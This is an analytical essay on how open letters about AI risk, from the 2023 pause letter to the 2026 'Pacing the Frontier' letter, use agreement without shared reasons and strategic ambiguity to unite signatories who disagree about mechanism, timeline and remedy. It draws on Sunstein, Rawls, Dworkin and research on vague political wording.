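# Incompletely theorized agreements and strategic ambiguity in AI risk coalitions

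## What are agreements without shared reasons, and which AI statements rely on them?

Open letters about the risks of artificial intelligence have appeared regularly since 2023. Heads of AI companies have signed them alongside some of their harshest critics, and academics alongside politicians and clergy. The signatories often disagree about how AI could cause harm, how soon, and what anyone should do about it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of agreement without shared reasons and political scientists' work on deliberately ambiguous wording help explain how people who disagree this much can still support the same words.

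The shortest of the texts, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, shows the puzzle best. Published on 30 May 2023, it is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and outspoken critic of the industry. He explained in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that the sentence sounds equally true to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default. Two days after publication, another signatory, the security expert Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction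 at all. He had read the sentence as meaning that AI deserves about as much effort as future pandemics.

They disagreed just as much about policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken in favour of government licences for makers of the largest models (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Schneier wanted governments to give more weight to the harm AI already does. A legislator who had only the sentence and the list of names could not have worked out which policy to pursue.

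### Missing reasons and open content

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on a conclusion among people who do not share, and need not state, the deeper reasons for it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) introduced the term for legal disputes in which the participants settle the result and give fairly narrow explanations for it, but leave fundamental principle alone. Suppose a town council votes to close a street to cars on Sundays. One councillor wants children to play there, another wants quiet, and a third hopes the cafés will do better. They have no common theory of what streets are for, but they don't need one because all three reasons support the closure.

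Strategic ambiguity is wording that someone deliberately leaves open to several readings because this helps the author or the coalition. (A coalition here is any set of people or organisations that publicly support the same text or demand, whether or not they work together.) The same council could have voted to make the street "friendlier to people". Each councillor would then have pictured a different change, and the vote would not have been enough to justify putting up a barrier.

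Constructive ambiguity is the diplomatic form of this. Negotiators leave a disputed point open so that the parties can sign an agreement on the rest. Two governments that both claim an island might sign a fishing treaty covering "the waters around the island" without stating who owns it. Their boats could then fish there without either government giving up its claim.

In Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, the parties settle the content but not the reasons, while both kinds of ambiguity leave the content open. A rough test is to ask two signatories separately what should happen next. If they describe the same act but give different reasons, they have an incompletely theorized agreement. If they describe different acts, they agree only on the wording. The May 2023 sentence contains neither a reason nor an act.

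The 2023 sentence also departs from Sunstein's account, in which people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Its organisers moved toward a more general statement instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or about the steps to prevent them, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

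### The four statements

This section refers often to four texts. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, asked all AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement two months later. In October 2025, the Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, 2025), whose preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The most recent text is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of that work, though supporters disagree about what exactly to limit.

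| Date | Text and organiser | Demand | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | How to measure "more powerful"; the content of the safety rules to write during the pause |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | How the harm would come about, when, who should act, and how |
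| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | What counts as superintelligence, as consensus and as support; who enforces the prohibition |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies | US government support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Whether, when and how far to slow down |

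The statements differ in how much they specify. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described its own 2023 sentence as an attempt to establish consensus about risk, the pause letter as a specific policy with a clear time frame, and the 2025 statement as combining consensus with a call for action. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, also places the 2025 statement between the other two. He signed it and the 2023 sentence but declined to sign the pause letter.

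By the test above, the pause letter comes closest to what Sunstein described. Its signatories could have been worried about propaganda, lost jobs or machines that nobody can control, all of which the letter mentions, but they all asked the laboratories for the same six-month pause. The 2026 letter is a mixed case. It makes a fairly definite request to the US government, but its signatories have not committed to any particular use of the tools they ask for.

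### Five ways of leaving a text open

The gaps in the right-hand column of the table are not all of one kind.

- A general term has a single meaning that many different actions satisfy. "Global priority" is one. A government could act on it with a research budget, a treaty or a licensing law, and no signatory could complain that it had misread the sentence.

- A term with two meanings is different, because a reader has to choose. The signatories of 2025 call for a "prohibition". In Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Institute's announcement of the statement (the online copy carries a date five months after the launch), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, says in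 the same announcement that experts want to ban superintelligence. The two men may well want similar things. But a legislative drafter who followed Russell would write a safety standard for developers to meet, and one who followed Tegmark would write a ban and then a clause on how it ends. "Superintelligence" has a similar problem, since the announcement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, where the preamble has "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at three quarters of such tasks would meet the first definition and probably not the second.

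- Silence is the simplest method. The sentence of May 2023 has no remedy, no date, no account of how extinction would happen, and no addressee.

- A threshold without a measure looks precise until someone has to apply it. "More powerful than GPT-4" could refer to the computation that goes into training, to scores on tests, or to what a system can do once people use it. A new model could be above the line on one of these and below it on another. The 2025 statement's "broad" consensus and "strong" public support are thresholds of the same sort.

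- Deferral hands the decision to a later procedure. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write that the world "may need the option to buy time" and ask for the means to do so, which leaves the decision to slow down for another day. The pause letter contains a deferral too: laboratories and outside experts were to write the safety protocols jointly, during the pause, to the standard "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

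Open wording can be strategic, but a drafter can also leave a threshold undefined out of haste or because no good measure exists. Hendrycks has said that the openness of the 2023 sentence was intended. The evidence that the pause letter was deliberately vague is weaker. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the organisers acknowledge that not all signatories fully agree with them and doubt that full consensus is possible. This shows that they knew about the disagreement, but not that they left "powerful" vague to accommodate it.

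The 2025 statement falls somewhere between. According to Zvi, Tegmark defended it by arguing that people rightly wanted to ban child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This argument for settling the details later suggests that the organisers did not regard the missing definitions as an oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, guessed that the drafters had added the "until proven safe" condition as a compromise to attract sceptics.

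### Mechanism, timeline and remedy

The signatories' disagreements fall under three heads, and a text can bridge one of them without bridging the others.

The mechanism is how AI would cause harm, such as through loss of control, misuse or concentration of power. When the 2023 sentence came out, Hendrycks spoke of "numerous pathways", including bioweapons (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*), but the sentence includes none of them. The longer texts instead listed many mechanisms, so that most readers could find their own concern among them. The 2025 preamble, for example, lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction.

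Timelines are harder to compare, because signatories seldom give dates and often revise them. In June 2023 Schneier endorsed a passage by three other researchers, who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. In 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the first names on the 2023 list, put the danger within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. AI advanced quickly in the three years between those remarks, so they are only loose evidence that signatories disagreed in 2023.

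How restrictive a statement seems depends on when the reader expects superintelligence. Zvi points out that the loudest opponents of the 2025 statement do not expect it within the next few years. If they are right, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would see the same prohibition as restricting work that companies have already begun.

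Signatories can disagree about the remedy, meaning what they want done. The pause letter mentions new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, audits, legal liability and public money for safety research, and a person could favour some of these and oppose others. Among the 2026 signatories, John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wants a coordinated slowdown.

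### Three signatories of one sentence

It would be convenient if each mechanism implied its own remedy. Three people who signed the 2023 sentence show how far that holds.

Bengio's concern is loss of control. He told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt desperate, with no notion of how anyone could fix the problem. His remedy now is technical. At LawZero, a non-profit that he launched in 2025, he is working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would not act in the world in pursuit of goals, and he says he is "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. (He has also signed the call for a prohibition, so the technical remedy is not his only one.)

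Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has worked on biological risk, of which an engineered pandemic is the extreme case. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which he wrote with Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, warns that AI tools for protein design open new routes to making genes that encode hazardous proteins. Their remedy is to screen the orders that customers place with companies that make DNA. Bengio's work would not replace this screening, because an AI system with no goals of its own could still give a dangerous design to someone who asked for one. People who focus on biological risk can also propose different remedies. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). He, Wang, Huot and colleagues (2025) examine how researchers apply protein models to the evolution of viruses, and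 they propose research on safeguards in the training and use of the models.

Alvin Graylin signed as China president of the electronics company HTC. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he disputes the belief that whoever first builds AI with general human-level ability will gain a permanent advantage. He compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate. Each can catch a hare alone, but one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In his view, the United States is now hunting the stag alone. He wants Washington to narrow its export controls to military and weapons-related threats and to open channels with Beijing on AI safety. The label "worried about a race" fits him only roughly, since he considers misuse by hackers and terrorists a bigger and more certain threat than misuse by states.

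These remedies are compatible. A government could fund Bengio's research, require DNA companies to screen their orders and start talks with Beijing in the same year, and the three men would mostly be competing for its money and attention. The proposals from Hendrycks and Graylin, two signatories who are both concerned with the race, conflict more sharply. Hendrycks, who organised the statement, has since joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in proposing a regime of deterrence. As Lawfare summarised it in an interview with him, great powers might sabotage each other's AI projects rather than risk domination by a rival or a catastrophic loss of control. Graylin wants Washington and Beijing to build trust through talks. A standing threat of sabotage would make that harder, though perhaps not impossible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while each kept missiles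 aimed at the other.

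## How does an incompletely theorized agreement work?

Hendrycks and Graylin could both sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 because signing it committed them neither to deterrence nor to talks with Beijing. Sunstein developed his theory for judges, who, unlike the signatories, have to decide which side wins. They often do so alongside colleagues who disagree with them about what the law is for, and then take up the next case with the same colleagues.

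In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) points out that hardly anyone theorizes a subject completely. This requires a general theory, such as the utilitarian view that the best act is the one that produces the most happiness. It also requires every step from that theory to a concrete conclusion, such as the right sentence for a burglar. Most people have only some of these pieces, and two people can agree on one piece while disagreeing about the rest or having no opinion on it.

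### Agreeing on a principle or on a result

People sometimes share a principle but disagree about what it requires. They may agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or support racial equality but disagree about university admissions policy. Their agreement is incomplete because nobody has specified the principle's content.

Constitutions often come about this way. Sunstein, who advised several governments in Eastern Europe after the fall of communism, says that the new constitutions there contained many abstract provisions whose meaning was soon in sharp dispute. Legislators do something similar when they create a regulatory agency and tell it to require whatever is "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves people who had no part in the bargain to decide what the word means. In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, the US Congress ordered the Labor Department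 to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Textile companies took this to mean that the benefits of a rule on cotton dust had to justify its costs. In 1981 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a rule was feasible if the industry could carry it out. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, called the phrase a "legislative mirage" that had looked different to different members of Congress.

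People can also agree on a result and disagree about the principle behind it. For example, one supporter of a law that protects endangered species may believe that people have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that a plant will yield a medicine. All three can vote for the law and agree that it stops a particular developer from draining a marsh. Sunstein says that people in this position usually still give reasons, which he calls low-level principles. These are compatible with several large theories and don't depend on any of them. "Low" is a relative term, like "big" or "old", and he admits that there is no procedure for telling a low-level principle from a high-level one.

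He also describes a form in which people agree on a mid-level principle but not on the theory behind it or how it applies to particular cases. For example, people may accept that the government can restrict speech only when it poses a clear and present danger, but disagree about why speech deserves protection and whether a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan is dangerous enough.

People can sincerely agree on a principle such as "equality" and discover only later that they meant different things by it. Their agreement can look like strategic ambiguity even if nobody planned to be ambiguous.

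In the lectures and in the 1995 article, Sunstein puts his weight on agreement about results. Judges who have agreed on equality still haven't decided whether the plaintiff gets her job back. If they argue about equality until they have a common theory, they may never decide. He therefore recommends that they stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the case and climb higher only if they have to. (A later essay of his, from 2007, deals with constitutional law and gives more attention to agreement on abstractions, because people who write a constitution can't wait for the cases.)

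Sunstein's best example of people setting theory aside to agree on particulars is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved. The members ranked them differently, though, and if each had insisted that some crime was worse than the one above it on the list, sentences would have risen without end. Others wanted the commission to choose the sentences that best deterred crime. No evidence connected small differences in punishment to the amount of crime, and Sunstein thinks the members would hardly have accepted deterrence as the whole purpose of punishment anyway. So they gave up on both theories, started from the average sentence in past cases, and gave specific, fairly modest reasons wherever they departed from it. Stephen Breyer, a member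 who later joined the Supreme Court, said they had been unable to do anything more rational because there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

### Sunstein's reasons and his limits on them

The most obvious advantage of agreeing on results is that people who would never agree on principles can still make decisions, as the commission did when it wrote its guidelines. Sunstein adds that a society would not be stable if every dispute reopened its most basic disagreements. He also thinks that judges show respect for one another and for the litigants when they don't attack convictions they can leave alone in deciding the case. For example, judges who wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, could do so without denying that a fetus is a human being.

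Leaving deeper principles unsettled matters most to those who lose. If a court rules against someone on narrow grounds, they "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein puts it. The court hasn't ruled out their whole outlook, and they may win next time with the same arguments. A losing side that expects another chance has less reason to defy the ruling.

Avoiding general theories can also improve decisions, for two reasons. First, general theories tend to be too simple for their subject. Someone who holds that free speech exists only to serve democracy will have trouble explaining why it should protect a novel about a love affair. Second, a theory that seems complete can keep the law from changing once people adopt it. Sunstein's example is the comparison of homosexual relations with incest, which many lawyers once took for granted and others later found bizarre. Because no court had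 settled on a final theory of equality, judges were free to drop the comparison when opinion changed.

The rest of his case is more specific to courts. Judges have little time and must treat thousands of earlier decisions as fixed, including ones that reflect quite different philosophies. An ambitious theorist would have to throw many of them out.

*Roe* shows the limits of the argument from stability. In 1992 five justices kept its central holding. Three relied heavily on precedent, while the other two defended the original decision more fully. The agreement held for thirty years, until new justices who accepted neither argument formed a majority and overruled *Roe* in 2022. A precedent with a single, fully worked-out justification might well have been overruled too. But newcomers may have no reason to accept a result that others agreed on, and without one the agreement does not bind them.

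Sunstein acknowledges that his theory has limits. People can agree on something and still be wrong. Everyone might understand a rule that nobody under twenty may work, and it would still be a bad rule. He concedes that the Sentencing Commission, by relying on past practice, may have adopted judgments that came from ignorance or prejudice. He also accepts that convictions deserve an open challenge if they rest on demonstrable mistakes of fact or logic, or if they deny the dignity of some human beings.

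Another of Sunstein's limits matters more for AI coalitions. His preference for low-level reasons is a rule for judges, who are unelected in the federal courts and lack the means to reorganise society. He sees no taboo on large theories of what is right when they are used in democratic politics, and points out that they played a part in the Civil War, the New Deal, the women's movement and the environmental movement. People who campaign about AI are therefore free to argue from first principles. If they choose not to, they need a different reason from judges, such as wanting more people to join them.

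### The Universal Declaration and the National Commission

The best-known remark about agreement without shared reasons dates from the drafting of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, asked philosophers and public figures from many traditions what they thought human rights rested on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, wrote the introduction to the published replies. He recalled a meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

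The diplomats who wrote the Declaration were careful about the same thing. An earlier version of its first article stated that nature had endowed human beings with reason and conscience. The Brazilian delegation wanted a reference to God, and the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, asked his colleagues to leave metaphysics out. The final text mentions neither God nor nature as the source of reason and conscience. In December 1948, 48 countries voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. (The drafters made little use of UNESCO's inquiry, so Maritain's story is evidence about the philosophers more than about the diplomats.)

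Many of the conclusions in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are rather abstract, although people often cite it as a pure case of agreement on conclusions. The right to an "adequate" standard of living, for example, doesn't specify how much a government must spend. Governments took another eighteen years to turn the Declaration into binding treaties. They wrote two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights, because they could not agree that both kinds of right should create the same obligations. The Declaration is thus closest to Sunstein's middle form, in which people agree on a principle but not on why it holds or on everything it requires.

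The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects is a better example of agreement on results. The US Congress created it in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, psychologists and ethicists, and they came from several religions or had none. The commission had to recommend rules for research on people who could not easily refuse, such as children and prisoners.

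The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the commission and later described its meetings in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which he wrote with Albert Jonsen, one of its eleven members. By his account, the members usually agreed, or came close, when they discussed a specific kind of research. They differed when they explained their votes, because each appealed to different principles. Toulmin concluded that their certainty was about "what was specifically at stake" in particular kinds of situation.

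Their rules for research on children show how this worked. The members started with studies no more dangerous than a routine medical examination. Almost nobody minded these if the parents agreed and the child did not object. Next came riskier studies that might help the child taking part, and then somewhat riskier ones that could help only other children. At each step the members compared the new kind of study with one they had already considered and asked what further protection it needed. A Catholic who reasoned from natural law and a doctor who weighed costs and benefits could both make these comparisons.

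Toulmin had a philosophical thesis to defend, and not everyone who was there accepted all of it. The commission did eventually publish a statement of principles, the Belmont Report of 1979, which names respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, who drafted much of the report, accepted that the members had often reached agreement through cases but thought that shared principles had guided them all along. He and Toulmin may both be right, since principles this general fit many moral theories and would not have decided the cases alone. The members also met regularly for almost four years and looked at the same material, which let them find out whether they saw the same thing in the same case. People who sign an open letter may never meet, so they have much less opportunity to do this.

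### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

John Rawls hoped to find agreement on general principles instead. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could support the same basic institutions by sharing principles of justice. He called this an overlapping consensus, meaning that each party supports the principles from within its own moral doctrine and doesn't have to accept the others' reasons. For example, a believer may support freedom of religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because he values autonomy, and someone with no general philosophy because he finds persecution appalling.

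Sunstein says that incompletely theorized agreements are related to Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. But Sunstein is interested in people who disagree on general principles but can agree on individual cases, while he takes Rawls to be interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions. Rawls thought that deeper conflicts required more abstract discussion. Sunstein thinks this may work in some societies, but he notes that people in actual democracies also disagree about justice and tend to distrust abstractions.

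Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power does. His example of a modus vivendi was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other where neither side could defeat the other, and Rawls expected that toleration would have ended as soon as one side became strong enough. A party to an overlapping consensus would keep to the agreement even if it gained the upper hand, because its own doctrine gives it a reason to.

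Sunstein's definition of an incompletely theorized agreement requires only that people agree on the conclusion, so one person's reason for agreeing may be moral while another's is tactical. Suppose two AI companies support a pause. The first thinks it would be wrong to train a larger system before anyone knows how to control it. The second wants time to catch up with a competitor and would resume training once it had caught up. A reader could not tell from the agreement's wording that the second company might leave within the year.

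### Dworkin's objection

This is one reason to want people to say why they agree. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher and one of Sunstein's most prominent critics, gave others in *In Praise of Theory* (1997). He argued that when a judge declares that the law favours one side, she implies that the principle behind her ruling is sound and fits the rest of the law. Someone may then show her a well-established decision that conflicts with that principle. She has to find a more general principle that accounts for both, or give one of them up, and the new principle may be challenged in the same way. Dworkin called this move to more general principles "justificatory ascent". Most cases don't require it, but a judge can't know in advance which ones will.

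One of Sunstein's own examples illustrates Dworkin's claim that "analogy without theory is blind". Courts have held that an employer may not fire a worker for serving on a jury, and it seems to follow that an employer may not fire a worker for refusing to lie under oath. Suppose a third worker is fired for telling a newspaper that the factory was polluting a river. Some judges may have protected the juror because employers must not force people to break the law. Those judges have no reason yet to protect the third worker, who had no legal duty to call the newspaper. Others may have protected the juror because employers must not punish good citizenship, and they probably do have a reason to protect her. All of the judges agreed on the first two cases, but they can't tell whether ruling against the third worker would be consistent until they give their reasons for those decisions.

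Another part of the objection is that people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons may all be wrong, and if they keep their reasons to themselves, nobody else can check those reasons.

Sunstein had answered much of this before Dworkin's article appeared, since he was already arguing against Dworkin's earlier book, *Law's Empire* (1986). The ideal judge in that book, Hercules, has superhuman ability and all the time he needs. Real judges lack both, and they work with law that many people made at different times, often through compromises between self-interested groups. Sunstein considers it extremely unlikely that a single set of principles runs through all of it. He also does not accept that judges who reason from case to case do so blindly. He argues that they must treat like cases alike, so they need a principle that explains why two cases are alike. In the case of the polluted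 river, they would have to choose between "no forced crimes" and a broader principle, but they would not need a complete theory of what employers and employees owe each other.

This reply succeeds as a description of how a divided court can reach a decision. It also brings Dworkin and Sunstein closer than their rhetoric suggests. Dworkin did not expect judges to turn to more abstract theory unless something forced them to, and Sunstein lets them do so when necessary. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how often that happens and how abstract a judge's reasoning should then become.

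The reply is weaker on error. Judges could drop the comparison between homosexual relations and incest because they had not committed to a final theory. But fairly abstract arguments about equality and dignity did much to persuade people that the comparison was a bad one. Sunstein accepts that people move to more abstract arguments to expose bias, confusion and inconsistency, but he would prefer that judges seldom do so. His courts can be modest about theory as long as someone else, in politics or in the universities, is arguing about it.

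### The four AI statements by form

The sentence of May 2023 is an agreement on an abstraction. Its signatories share a priority but name no act, much like people who favour equality and have yet to discuss a case. Nobody has the job of deciding what a "global priority" requires, whereas a constitution usually comes with courts that eventually decide what its clauses require. Sunstein's case is for agreement on particulars, so it doesn't directly support the sentence, though some of his reasons carry over. Critics and heads of AI companies could sign together without attacking each other's convictions, and all of them remained free to change their minds. But his main reason, that people who disagree can still decide something, doesn't apply here, because the signatories decided nothing that anyone could carry out.

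The six-month pause comes closer to an incompletely theorized agreement. A person can support six months without a theory of how long safety research takes, just as drivers, in Sunstein's example, can accept a limit of 60 miles per hour without a theory of criminal punishment. But "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify how to measure power. And unlike judges, who can put their agreements into effect, the signatories could only ask the laboratories to stop.

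The 2025 call for a prohibition fits the middle form better than it fits an agreement on an act, because its signatories have neither a common reason for the prohibition nor a settled view of what it covers. They share a principle of roughly the same kind as "clear and present danger", namely that nobody should build the prohibited technology until certain conditions hold.

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for the tools now and leaves the question of their use for later. Sunstein says that rules and analogies help a divided society "to make it unnecessary to obtain agreement where agreement is impossible". The employees who signed the paper did something similar, since they can work together on the tools as long as nobody has to decide whether to use them.

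All four groups differ from Sunstein's judges in what they disagree about. The disputes Sunstein describes are mainly about values, and a dispute over whether free speech serves autonomy or democracy can go on indefinitely without anyone being proved wrong. People who sign statements about AI disagree largely about facts, such as whether developers will be able to control more capable systems and how soon those systems will exist. Experiments and events can settle some of these disagreements. The argument from mutual respect is therefore weaker here, since a forecast is seldom part of anyone's deepest identity and most forecasters expect others to challenge it. The argument for leaving room to change is stronger, because new evidence can change people's minds. But that evidence can also break up the agreement if it shows some signatories that the danger they had in mind isn't real.

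Hendrycks was probably right that a list of 30 interventions would have weakened the 2023 sentence. But a group that follows Sunstein's advice, which Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed applying to AI policy in 2021, only has to agree on one. It can look through the 30 for a measure that people with different fears would all support, such as a duty to report serious accidents, and ask for that. Someone worried about loss of control and someone worried about bioweapons could both want those reports, and a legislator would know what to draft.

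## What does a coalition gain and lose by leaving its text open?

The organisers of the 2023 sentence chose open wording over a single shared measure. Managers, politicians and lobbyists face the same choice, and researchers have studied the effects of vague wording in those settings. It seems to put off fewer people than one might expect, but it is much less certain that supporters will still agree when somebody has to write a rule.

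### Ambiguity inside organisations

In the early 1980s, most teachers of organisational communication told people to be clear. Eisenberg disagreed in a 1984 article, *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*. He argued that people in organisations have several goals that often conflict, so clarity is a poor standard for judging how well they communicate. For example, a university president who promises to "put students first" may want professors to teach smaller classes and the finance office to hold down fees, but prefer not to announce which matters more.

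Her slogan gives her what Eisenberg called "unified diversity". The professors and the accountants can both work towards it, each with their own idea of what it requires. It also leaves her room to change course. If money runs short next year, she can give up on smaller classes, hold down fees, and still claim to be putting students first. If a professor complains that she promised smaller classes, she can truthfully deny it.

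Eisenberg also thought that vague wording amplifies whatever listeners already think of the speaker, which helps people in privileged positions keep them. Staff who trust the president will assume she has a sensible plan, while those who distrust her may suspect cuts but have no definite statement to hold against her.

The 2023 sentence gave its signatories much the same freedom. Schneier could keep his name on it while doubting that AI would cause extinction, and the company heads could continue training larger models.

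*Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* applies Eisenberg's theory to a New Zealand science-funding agency during a major reorganisation. It argues that vague language can help such an agency manage stakeholders with competing demands and encourage them to respond in varied and creative ways. This makes sense for a body that hands out grants, because it can fund both a geologist and a nutritionist who read the same goal differently. But a legislature that wants to limit the size of AI training runs can't leave the limit open, because it has to choose a size.

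Other researchers see ambiguity as an obstacle. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe both views and quote two colleagues who think that a highly ambiguous situation is beyond repair because "it is not known what to remedy". A coalition can have the same problem if its members agree that governments are neglecting a "global priority" but have no common list of what the governments have failed to do.

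### Words that attract a coalition

In 2016, the political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Cox described ideas they call coalition magnets. Such an idea has several meanings, so groups with different interests can each find one that suits them. It also needs policy entrepreneurs, people with enough standing to take the idea from group to group and build a coalition around it. Béland and Cox give sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity as examples.

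Sustainable development is an example of a goal left open to interpretation. In 1987 a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, then prime minister of Norway, defined it as meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. An environmental group could read this as a limit on growth, while the government of a poor country could point to "the needs of the present" and read it as a right to grow. Both could attend the same conferences and support the same declarations, but they could not have used the definition to settle whether to build a particular dam.

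The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety acted as the entrepreneurs for the statements on AI. They chose the words, approached well-known people and released the names together. The idea of a coalition magnet describes quite well how the statements gathered support. It also points to a risk, because people who popularise an open word cannot stop others from using it. Oil companies now publish sustainability reports, for example, and environmentalists who dislike this cannot stop them by appealing to an agreed definition of sustainability, because there isn't one.

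### Why candidates avoid clear positions

Political scientists worked out the mathematics of vague wording for elections. Kenneth Shepsle's 1972 article treated a vague candidate as a lottery. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, set out the idea as follows. A voter gets utility $u(x)$ from policy $x$, and the utility is highest at the policy she likes best. A precise candidate at position $p$ gives her $u(p)$. A vague candidate might adopt any of several policies $a$, with probability density $f(a)$, so the voter has to take an average:

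$$EU = \int u(a)\,f(a)\,da$$

Suppose a voter wants 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The incumbent will certainly choose 5, while the challenger is equally likely to choose 0 or 10, so both average 5. If the voter's loss is the square of the distance from 0, her loss is 25 with the incumbent and averages 50 with the challenger, so she prefers the incumbent. If her loss is the square root of the distance, it is about 2.2 with the incumbent and averages about 1.6 with the challenger, so she prefers the challenger. In the second case, 10 is only about 40 per cent worse for her than 5, so the chance of getting exactly what she wants is worth the risk.

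Shepsle showed that a challenger can use ambiguity against an incumbent whose position everyone knows, if enough voters are willing to gamble. Voters who agree exactly with the incumbent have no reason to gamble, since they can only lose.

*Ambiguous platforms and correlated preferences* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which candidates often chose ambiguous platforms, and voters away from the centre liked them more when the other candidate was a known centrist. This fits Shepsle's account, although the voters may instead have assumed that the ambiguous candidate agreed with them. Similarly, a person who wants an indefinite ban on AI and a person who wants no restraint might both prefer a vague promise of action to a definite licensing law halfway between their positions.

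Benjamin Page offered a different explanation in 1976 that does not depend on voters liking to gamble. Candidates have limited time and voters have limited attention. A candidate who talks about peace and prosperity pleases nearly everyone, while one who takes a specific stand on a divisive issue annoys whoever is on the other side. Candidates therefore spend most of their time on what people agree about and say little about the rest.

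Page's account fits the 2023 sentence better than Shepsle's does, because the sentence names no remedy for signatories to bet on. The 2025 "prohibition" is more like Shepsle's lottery, because a signatory might end up with either Russell's safety requirements or Tegmark's ban.

### How voters responded to vague candidates

It is hard to tell from real elections whether vagueness wins votes, because candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences that will forgive it, and voters learn more about the candidates they already like. Tomz and Van Houweling therefore ran an experiment in August 2007 with 1,001 American adults recruited by a polling firm to represent the country.

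Each person first said how much the government should spend on services such as health and education, choosing one of seven positions from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between two candidates, one with a precise position and one who wanted to increase or decrease services but did not say by how much, and so might have held any of three positions. In later rounds, the vague candidate's range was nearer the middle. Half the participants saw candidates identified by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

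Some later rounds repeated a contest the participant had already seen, but replaced the vague candidate with a precise one whose position was the midpoint of the vague candidate's range. Tomz and Van Houweling could then count how many people switched because of the vagueness alone.

| Result | Candidates with letters | Candidates with parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the vague candidate, average over all contests | 50% | 50% |
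| Chose the vague candidate when both were equally close | 48% | 56% |
| Net effect of vagueness on a candidate's support | +0.8 points | +2.1 points |
| The same in close contests | +2.6 points | +3.6 points |

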